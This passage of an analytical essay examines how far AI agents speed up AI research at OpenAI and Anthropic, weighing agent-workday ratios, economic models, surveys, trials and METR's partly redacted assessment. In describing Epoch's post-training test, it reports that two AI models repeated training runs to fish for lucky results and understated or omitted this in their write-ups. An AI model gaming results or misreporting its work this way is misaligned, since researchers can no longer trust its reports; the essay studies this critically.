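The project also allows a rare comparison between agent-workdays and human workdays. The agents worked for 800 hours, or 100 agent-workdays, and gained about one percentage point per agent-workday. Two people worked for a week, or about ten human workdays, and gained about 2.3 points per workday. On this problem, an agent-workday therefore produced a little over 40% of the gain from a human workday. This comparison may understate what the agents can do, since the last points are usually the hardest to gain, and one project is weak evidence about the average.

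Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can make the smaller decisions involved in leading research. It selected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 were judged better 51% of the time, and those from its best model of April 2026 were judged better 64% of the time.

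The Next Web reported the 51% as the rate at which Claude "matched the human's judgment". This overstates Claude's judgment, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. A model could win most of these comparisons and still have worse judgment than the researchers in general. The improvement between the two models is better evidence, although the judge was also Claude and may share the models' biases about what makes a good next step.

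### A share of what?

Even with a clear definition of "leads", the 26% would depend on how Anthropic adds up the work. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that take an hour each, and people lead 74 that take four hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only 8% of the hours.

The share can also rise without Claude taking over anything that people used to do. If a lab's staff lead 100 projects and keep all of them, while Claude starts leading 35 small investigations that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, Claude leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%. A reader of Redwood Research's blog similarly objected that measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes the work that a company chooses to do.

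Anthropic's measure still has an advantage over OpenAI's ratio, because it is meant to distinguish an agent that runs a project from one that follows detailed instructions.

### Thirty thousand agents

Press accounts also give a figure of about 30,000 agents running at once at Anthropic. It is tempting to set this beside OpenAI's 3.1, but turning a number of agents at one moment into a ratio requires the average number running over the whole day:

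agent-workday ratio = (average number of agents running × 24 ÷ 8) ÷ human workdays that day

Suppose the agents work for 3,000 people (an invented number). If an average of 30,000 agents run throughout the day, the total is 90,000 agent-workdays and the ratio is 30. If 30,000 is a one-hour peak and no agents run for the rest of the day, the total is 3,750 agent-workdays and the ratio is 1.25. OpenAI's ratio lies between these two, so the figure of 30,000 is not enough to tell which company uses agents more heavily.

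A few people might also account for most of the 30,000. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in June that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning. On some days the number reaches tens of thousands, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (Goldman, 2026). On such a day, his agents alone could come close to the company-wide figure.

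### The measures side by side

| Measure | Unit | What can change it without more progress | Latest value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workday ratio, OpenAI | Agent-workdays per human workday | Slower agents, waiting, more subagents | 3.1 (August 2026) | OpenAI |
| Agent use by the median researcher, OpenAI | Dollars per day at API prices | More expensive models, agents that get stuck | $2,400 (October 2026) | The Rundown AI |
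| Code per researcher, OpenAI | Multiple of an earlier average | Longer code, easier changes, rewriting | 7.45 (October 2026) | OpenAI |
| Code per engineer, Anthropic | Multiple of lines merged per day in 2024 | Longer code, easier changes, quicker review | 8 (second quarter of 2026) | Anthropic |
| Code written by Claude, Anthropic | Share of merged code | Low-value code that people would not have written | Over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
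| Experiments, OpenAI | Experiments per active experimenter | More chips, smaller experiments, repeated runs | Record high (August 2026) | OpenAI |
| Requests for help, OpenAI | New posts per day in one channel | Better documentation, more reliable infrastructure | Down by more than half since January (September 2026) | 凤凰网 |
| Research led by Claude, Anthropic | Share of AI research and development | Extra small projects, a looser meaning of "leads" | 26% (September 2026) | Campbell |
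| Agents running at once, Anthropic | Number of agents | A brief peak, a few very heavy users | About 30,000 (September 2026) | Press accounts |

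## Why more agent labor need not speed research in proportion

Suppose an hour of agent runtime were worth an hour of a researcher's time. Agents would then add 3.1 workdays of labor to every human workday at OpenAI, making total labor 4.1 times human labor alone. Research still might not go 4.1 times faster, because agents do some kinds of work much better than others and research needs chips as well as labor. Three simple models show how much of the extra labor could be wasted.

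### If agents speed up only part of the work

The first model divides research into a part that agents speed up and a part that they leave alone:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ g)

Here s is the share of the original working time that agents speed up, and g is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 50 go to writing code and fixing failed runs. If agents make that work 4.1 times faster, it takes about 12 days and the whole project takes about 62, a speed-up of 1.6 times. Even if agents finished their half instantly, the other half would still take 50 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.

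The result depends heavily on s, the share of the work that agents speed up. If s is 80%, the whole project goes 2.5 times as fast, and the limit is 5 times. If s is 20%, it goes only 1.2 times as fast and cannot exceed 1.25 times, however many agents the lab runs. OpenAI likewise warns that the least automatable tasks "will take on a larger share of researcher effort". In the 100-day project, the work that agents cannot help with grows from half of the time to 80%.

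The model also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. METR (2026) discusses an estimate in which workers use Claude for 11% of their tasks, weighted by wages, and those tasks take 80% less time. The formula above gives a gain of about 10%, but the estimate is around 17% because it accounts for people doing more of the tasks that have become faster. METR suspects that 17% is too high.

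### If labor and chips share the credit

The second model is the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use for almost everything:

P = L^a × K^(1 − a)

P is the rate of research progress, L is labor and K is the computing power available for experiments. All three equal 1 before the agents arrive. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters compared with computing power. If K stays the same and a is 0.5, raising L to 4.1 makes research 4.1^0.5, or about 2.0, times as fast. If a is 0.3, research is about 1.5 times as fast.

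This time there is no ceiling, but each addition of labor helps less than the one before. With a at 0.5, a lab would need almost 17 times the labor to go 4.1 times faster on the same chips. If it also had 4.1 times the chips, it would need only 4.1 times the labor.

The result depends heavily on *a*, which nobody has measured well. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested 0.55, which gives a speed-up of 2.2.

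### If labor cannot stand in for chips

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, enough labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. This may be too generous. If the only way to test an idea is to train a large model for a month, a thousand agents without chips cannot test it at all. The third model has an extra parameter for this:

P = (c × K^r + (1 − c) × L^r)^(1 ÷ r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight c is the importance of computing power at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can use one input in place of the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, the cheapest mix has σ% more computing per worker. Labor and computing are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

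With c at 0.5 and σ at 0.25, 4.1 units of labor make research only 1.25 times faster, and no amount of labor can make it more than 1.26 times faster. This result depends mainly on σ. Computing power sets the limit, so doubling the lab's chips would double it.

| Model | Speed-up with 4.1 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents speed up half the work | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
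| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.5 | 2.0 | 10 | None |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.0 | None |
| Poor substitutes, σ = 0.25, equal weights | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Good substitutes, σ = 2.58, equal weights | 2.3 | 35 | None |

The models' estimates differ by less than a factor of two at 4.1 times the labor, but by a factor of almost thirty at 100 times. The dispute about chips therefore matters much more for forecasting a world in which agents do nearly all the research than for interpreting OpenAI's figure for August.

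### Four workers or one fast worker

In all these models, 4.1 people are equivalent to one person who works 4.1 times faster. This overstates what the agents contribute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that speeding up researchers tenfold is quite different from giving each of them a team of ten. The faster researchers would in effect live through ten days in each calendar day, while a team of ten has to divide the work, wait for one another's results and hold meetings.

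The agent-workday ratio adds up agents that run side by side, so it resembles the team more than the fast worker. Economists often handle this with another exponent. If 4.1 parallel workers get only 4.1^0.5, or 2.0, times as much done as one, then the Cobb-Douglas speed-up with a at 0.5 falls from 2.0 to 1.4. (The exponent for parallel work is invented. Agents may coordinate better than people, or worse.)

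Faster algorithmic research speeds up model progress less than proportionally, because labs also improve their models by using more computing power for training. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for capabilities to advance twice as fast because of software alone. By the same reasoning, algorithms that improve twice as fast would make capabilities advance 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. If labor and experiments are equally important, 4.1 units of labor would roughly double the pace of algorithmic improvement.

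That faster pace would not last on its own either, because researchers find the easy improvements first and the next ones take more work. Cotra concludes that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed.

### How far chips limit research

Labs use research computing for much more than the training run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, list experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, testing new ideas and training models that labs never release. An agent can write the code for any of these in minutes, but running that code still takes time on the chips.

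Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what labs have bought, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If labs responded by buying much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes. This approach gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

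But the labs' models were also getting bigger, so an experiment close to the size of the leading model needed more chips each year. Its price rose faster than wages even though each unit of computing got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labor is useless without extra experiments. The same 27 data points are therefore consistent with 4.1 units of labor making research 2.3 times faster or no faster at all, depending on which measure is used.

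I would not put much weight on either number.

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, the ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most. The number of large experiments a lab can run is its research computing divided by its training computing, so the assumption makes that number constant. It is hard to learn from such data how labs trade off people against experiments, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong.

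The first estimate is also fragile, because σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but labor and chips become complements when σ is below 1. For a ratio of 3.1 this matters little, since the speed-up would still be just under 2.0.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that chips for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves it out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including human labor and the chips that run the agents. Those chips could often run experiments instead. If agents took 10% of a lab's experimental computing, the Cobb-Douglas speed-up would fall from 2.0 to 1.9.

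A different reply is that labs will also add computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to buy more chips for them. With Greenblatt's exponents, 4.1 units of labor and twice the chips make research 3.0 times faster, compared with 2.2 for the labor alone. Anyone who looked only at the agent-workday ratio would wrongly attribute the speedup from the extra chips to the agents.

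OpenAI seems to have been short of chips in August. When it restricted its Astra model, other work soon took up most of the computing power this freed. A lab with spare chips would have had less reason to find new uses for them so quickly.

### Kwa's argument from code

Kwa's note for METR starts from what researchers produce, so it does not need to assume anything about the value of an agent-hour. It asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work, at everything they do, to match the help they get from AI. Kwa calls this researcher uplift. The basic argument has six premises:

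1. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per person as they did in 2021–2024.
2. A line of code is worth as much to research as it was then.
3. Before AI, researchers spent half their time on code.
4. Code and other work combine according to the Cobb-Douglas formula, with the share of time spent on code as the exponent.
5. AI does not help with anything except code.
6. Researchers divide their time in the way that most helps their research.

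The uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The fifth premise makes the estimate too low. If AI also made other work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would be 3.2. The fourth premise matters very little, although it looks like the weakest. Kwa tries values of σ from 0.5 to 2, this time between code and other work, and gets an uplift of 2.75 to 2.91. The overall benefit is nearly the same whether researchers produced eight times the code by coding 23 times faster and spending 17% of their time on it, or by coding about five times faster and spending 83% of their time on it. This is partly luck, since the result is least sensitive to σ when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold rise here.

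The third premise, that researchers spend half their time on code, matters much more. Kwa got that figure by asking people what seemed reasonable, and says that a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift is 1.9 if researchers spend 30% of their time on code and 4.3 if they spend 70%.

Most of the argument is about the second premise. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. When he also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of the increase, because output rose from 2.5 times to 8 times the old level within two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code.

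Concise code can also have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. A colleague suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of only 1.6.

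Other commenters disputed the sixth premise. Much of Anthropic's new code may be for products, which bring in customers without advancing research. Staff may also write more code because managers can see it and count it. Kwa argues that researchers would not spend so much time on code unless it helped, but one could just as easily conclude that they are spending their time badly, and the data on code output are consistent with both explanations.

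Kwa's central estimate of the uplift to researchers is 2.5. That is plausible, but it depends on guesses about the value of code that only Anthropic could check. Research also needs chips, so it speeds up by less than the uplift to researchers. With Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 2.8 makes research as a whole 1.8 times faster, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5.

Kwa's formula implies that uplift at OpenAI rose only from 2.6 to 2.7 between July and October, even though the median researcher's spending on agents rose almost fifteenfold. The implied uplift rose so little because code per researcher grew only slightly.

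### Judgment as a bottleneck

One commenter on Kwa's note said that their team, which uses agents to write code, could now test many more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, the work that agents don't do includes the part that matters most. Two tests in 2026 examined this by giving agents whole research projects.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for tokens, chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS,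 a leading AI conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, got poor results and gave up. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unused. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it instead spent the whole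 $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused, according to R&D World.

Six days of continuous running equals 18 agent-workdays. At OpenAI's August ratio, that much agent time would accompany nearly six human workdays. In these two cases, it produced a few minor findings that interested the authors.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. I doubt this changed the verdict, since both papers were also over the conference's page limit and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance.

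*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that used a problem with a clear score. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method of post-training, which means refining a model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

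On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeated runs only briefly in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. A researcher who delegates work like this has to check every result, so some of the agents' labor creates more work for people.

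Lack of ideas was only part of the problem, because agents struggled even to implement a method they probably knew. Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. SDPO is a single method, and agents might do better at rediscovering others.

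### Why the gains could be larger

The first model above assumes that people and agents take turns on a project. A sensible lab would instead have agents do all the work they were good at, on several projects at once, so that people could spend all their time on the rest. In the example where agents can do half the work, people would get through twice as many projects, a speed-up of 2.0 instead of 1.6. The agents would need to supply only one agent-workday per human workday to keep up, so the other 2.1 would not speed research further.

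If agents could do at least 76% of the work, people could keep up with the rest, and all 4.1 units of labor would contribute to the speed-up, provided the lab had enough chips. The range of tasks agents can do may therefore matter more than how long they run. A new model that raised the share of work agents can do from 50% to 76% would double the speed-up without any increase in the ratio.

Labs can also widen that range by choosing problems that suit agents. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents have beaten human experts on several automatically scored research tasks, and that nobody knows how much of the work at leading labs is open-ended and how much is improving a known metric. If most of it is improving a known metric, poor judgment is a smaller obstacle than their two rejected papers suggest. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from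 a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks.

Agents might also ease the shortage of chips, by stopping failing runs early or learning more from small experiments. If they got twice as much out of the same chips, the Cobb-Douglas speed-up would rise from 2.0 to 2.9. Whitfill and Wu's preferred example of AI saving computing power is a smaller gain, from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Unsupervised agents have so far used chips wastefully, as Epoch's repeated training runs show, although a researcher watching them would presumably have stopped them.

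The agents in both tests are already out of date. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and expect that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models. Some of the same researchers warn in AI as Normal Technology that better judgment might only shift the bottleneck to something else, such as chips or data that only real-world experiments can provide.

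METR has looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers studied the company for 11 weeks and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence against a low limit on acceleration, because METR saw internal data that no other outsider has seen. Readers cannot check the finding, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

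## Estimates of the speed-up itself

Surveys, trials and outside assessments estimate how much AI speeds up research without assigning a value to an agent-hour or a line of code. The results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up. Some of that spread comes from who was studied and when, but a surprising amount comes from the wording of the questions.

### What researchers would give up

For its November 2026 post, OpenAI surveyed 101 of its researchers. It asked what share of staff and what share of computing power they would give up to keep their current agents. The median answers were 40% of staff and 30% of computing power.

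This is a better question than "how much faster are you?", which requires people to imagine doing last month's work without AI and carries no penalty for a wild guess. Most researchers have seen a colleague leave or a chip allocation shrink, and they know roughly how that affected their project. The trade-off also discourages exaggeration. If agents made everyone ten times as productive, a team of ten should be willing to lose nine people to keep them, but many people who would readily say "ten times" would hesitate to agree to that.

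The answers can be turned into a rough speed-up. If 60% of the staff with agents can do as much as the whole staff without them, agents multiply each person's labor by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. Call this number u. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, the answer about computing power then fixes a, the exponent on labor:

u^a × 0.7^(1 − a) = 1, so a ≈ 0.41

Research as a whole would go about 1.2 times (1.67^0.41) as fast as without agents. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the staff answer gives 1.3 and the computing answer 1.2. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats two medians as if they came from one person, but it is hard to get close to a doubling from these answers.

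These estimates could still be wrong in either direction. They may be too high because somebody who agrees to lose 40% of the staff may be thinking of the least productive 40%. If those people do only 20% of the work, u falls to 1.25. Researchers have also reorganized their work around agents, so losing them tomorrow would hurt more than never having had them. The estimates may be too low if people don't like to say that they would swap a colleague for software, even when it would help the project. The survey's choices were also hypothetical, and a researcher who knows exactly what agents do for one project may have little idea whether OpenAI's next model will arrive sooner because of them.

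### Value and speed

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students.

METR asked about speed and value separately. Speed meant how much longer the same tasks would take without AI. For value, METR asked three questions: how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement, and what fraction of the value would have existed without AI. The median gain in speed was threefold, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

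METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because hours saved on work that nobody would have done by hand, such as building an unimportant dashboard, count fully toward speed but hardly at all toward value. The value figure is therefore the better measure of how much faster research goes.

The figure is imprecise. The questions about months and the fraction of value should have given nearly the same result, since one is roughly the reciprocal of the other, but they did not. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people lose time coordinating, but the answers did not clearly show this. The respondents seem to have had a general sense that AI helps a lot and expressed it a little differently each time.

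In answers to retrospective questions with the same wording, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. METR considers averages this high plausible but found several reasons to doubt them. Its own employees, who knew about earlier research on how people overestimate these gains, reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they were more accurate or perhaps because they overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who gave answers of 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them, and it was confident that both were overstating their gains.

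The sample is also probably unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, although METR's staff and their contacts replied much more often. METR paid about 70% of the participants. People excited about AI tools are presumably more willing to fill in a long survey about them.

METR also asked respondents a trade-off question, about their own salary. The median participant said they would give up 29% of it to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, because employers get most of the benefit from a more productive employee, and because some people offered more than their whole estimated wage. It suggests actually taking the tools away for a month, with some probability. This would improve OpenAI's survey too, since answers are better evidence when respondents could lose their agents as a result. METR also recommends asking managers or people who study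 productivity, who are closer to deciding what the tools are worth to the company.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic's early surveys of its staff about AI's effect on their work were very small. METR counts fewer than 20 respondents in each of the surveys that accompanied Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so each person's answer makes up more than 5% of the result.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to the framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, such as its own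 tests of the model. It also said Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it, which is what every measure of acceleration is meant to detect.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled about 130 people on Slack, its office chat system, and reported a productivity gain of about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this should mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI completely in exchange for technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely.

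Reported gains have since risen further. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff now say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. By the arithmetic used above for OpenAI, they should be willing to lose about 92% of their colleagues to keep those models. OpenAI's researchers were willing to lose 40%, which implies a speed-up of 1.67 times. Anthropic's internal models may be better, but it is hard to believe they are better by enough to explain that difference. More likely, many of those who say "12 times" are thinking of how long last week's tasks would have taken without AI.

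### Timing developers with and without AI

A controlled trial times the work instead of relying on opinion. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR puts the average overestimate at 40 percentage points.

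The developers in the trial used the models of early 2025, mostly as assistants inside a code editor, so the 19% figure is not good evidence about the agents of late 2026. The finding that skilled people can be wrong about the direction of the effect on their own work is less outdated. The workers in METR's later survey, a different group, remembered a gain of 1.3 times for roughly the same period.

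METR ran a follow-up with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says the new data suggest a material acceleration. But METR no longer considers the method reliable, for reasons that apply to anyone else running such a trial.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's study, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to one hour and the other six to three hours. Together they take 22 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.8. If the developer holds back the four tasks that AI speeds up most, METR measures only the other six and finds a speed-up of 1.3. This bias grows as the tools improve, because there are more tasks that developers don't want to do by hand.

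Timing each task separately can also miss the gain from running several agents at once. If a developer has three agents work on three tasks for two hours, each task takes two hours from start to finish. A developer working by hand might also need two hours per task, so the timings would show no gain, although the first developer completes three times as much in that time.

Trials are also becoming more expensive, because measuring a tool that does a week's work in an hour means paying someone to spend a week doing that work without it. METR has been looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, but these lack the random assignment that made the trial convincing.

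### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside estimate of acceleration at a leading lab comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

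METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It stressed that this estimate was highly uncertain and that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times its earlier level. If the rate rose to only 1.3 times its earlier level, the same share would give 1.24 times.

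The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks". The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and mentions this limit only later. Models do worst on tasks that call for judgment, so an estimate that leaves those tasks out may be of little use for predicting how soon agents will be able to lead research.

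METR's figure compares how fast models improve now with how fast they improved before, whereas the surveys compare a person's work with AI to the same person's work without it. Anthropic's staff were already using coding agents for part of METR's baseline period, so the acceleration relative to a world without AI could be somewhat larger than METR's figure.

### The index behind the estimate

METR had to put models from different years on one scale, and for this it used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No single benchmark works for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right and the scores stop moving. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is at the same time as it estimates how capable each model is:

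expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d × (C − B)))

C is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and d is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If d is 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73%, and one 20 points more capable should score 88%. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap, so new benchmarks can replace old ones that have become too easy.

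The scale is arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and only changes in slope can be interpreted as acceleration. Even that interpretation requires a point near the top of the scale to represent as much progress as a point near the bottom, which the formula assumes. Another measure of progress, such as the length of tasks that models can do, might show more or less acceleration in the same models.

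Anthropic's version is called AECI. OpenAI lists its own version among the outputs of research in its November post, alongside code and experiments. A company's version can include models it has not released, which can change the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. METR's capability update from the same month, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers only public models, so it does not capture this effect.

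METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which could explain the gap.

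### Other reasons for a steeper line

METR's graph includes so few models that more than one explanation fits the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw the graph in several ways. One version, which matches the data quite well, shows a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by faster growth. If this version is correct, part of the apparent acceleration came from a single move to a larger kind of model, which Anthropic cannot repeat every few months.

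*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page on the forum LessWrong, raises a more serious objection. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused the change. This was around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up in 2024, but they showed a similar one in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later.

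METR concedes that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, reads the report as saying that AI is the main reason models are still improving at the higher rate. The gains from a new training method should be largest early and then shrink, unless the lab keeps spending more on it. This makes METR's view plausible, but OpenAI's steeper trend line after 2024 also stayed roughly straight, even though agents did not help much at first.

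Faster growth in computing power can make these indexes rise faster. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, half from more training compute and half from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the index keeps rising at that rate. But if the lab starts increasing training compute sixteenfold a year, the contribution from compute doubles and the index rises 22.5 points a year. Progress is then 1.5 times as fast without any contribution from agents. Extra chips for experiments can also speed up improvements in algorithms.

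To separate these causes, you need to know how quickly a lab's computing grew and how the lab divided it between training and experiments. METR had such data from Anthropic. Outsiders studying OpenAI's index have only the company's remark in September that available computing had "grown significantly since 2025".

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they might help its competitors move faster. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

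According to Cotra, the redacted parts include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is what keeps progress fast. Readers can therefore examine the slope of the index but not METR's argument about its cause, which is what nostalgebraist's objection concerns. Full publication might not settle the matter either. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

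METR's judgment is still worth taking seriously. The organization is funded by donations, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their judgment is more persuasive because they changed their minds after seeing the data.

The assessment also showed that a company can describe the same estimate in two ways that both sound accurate. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly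 two" would have been more informative.

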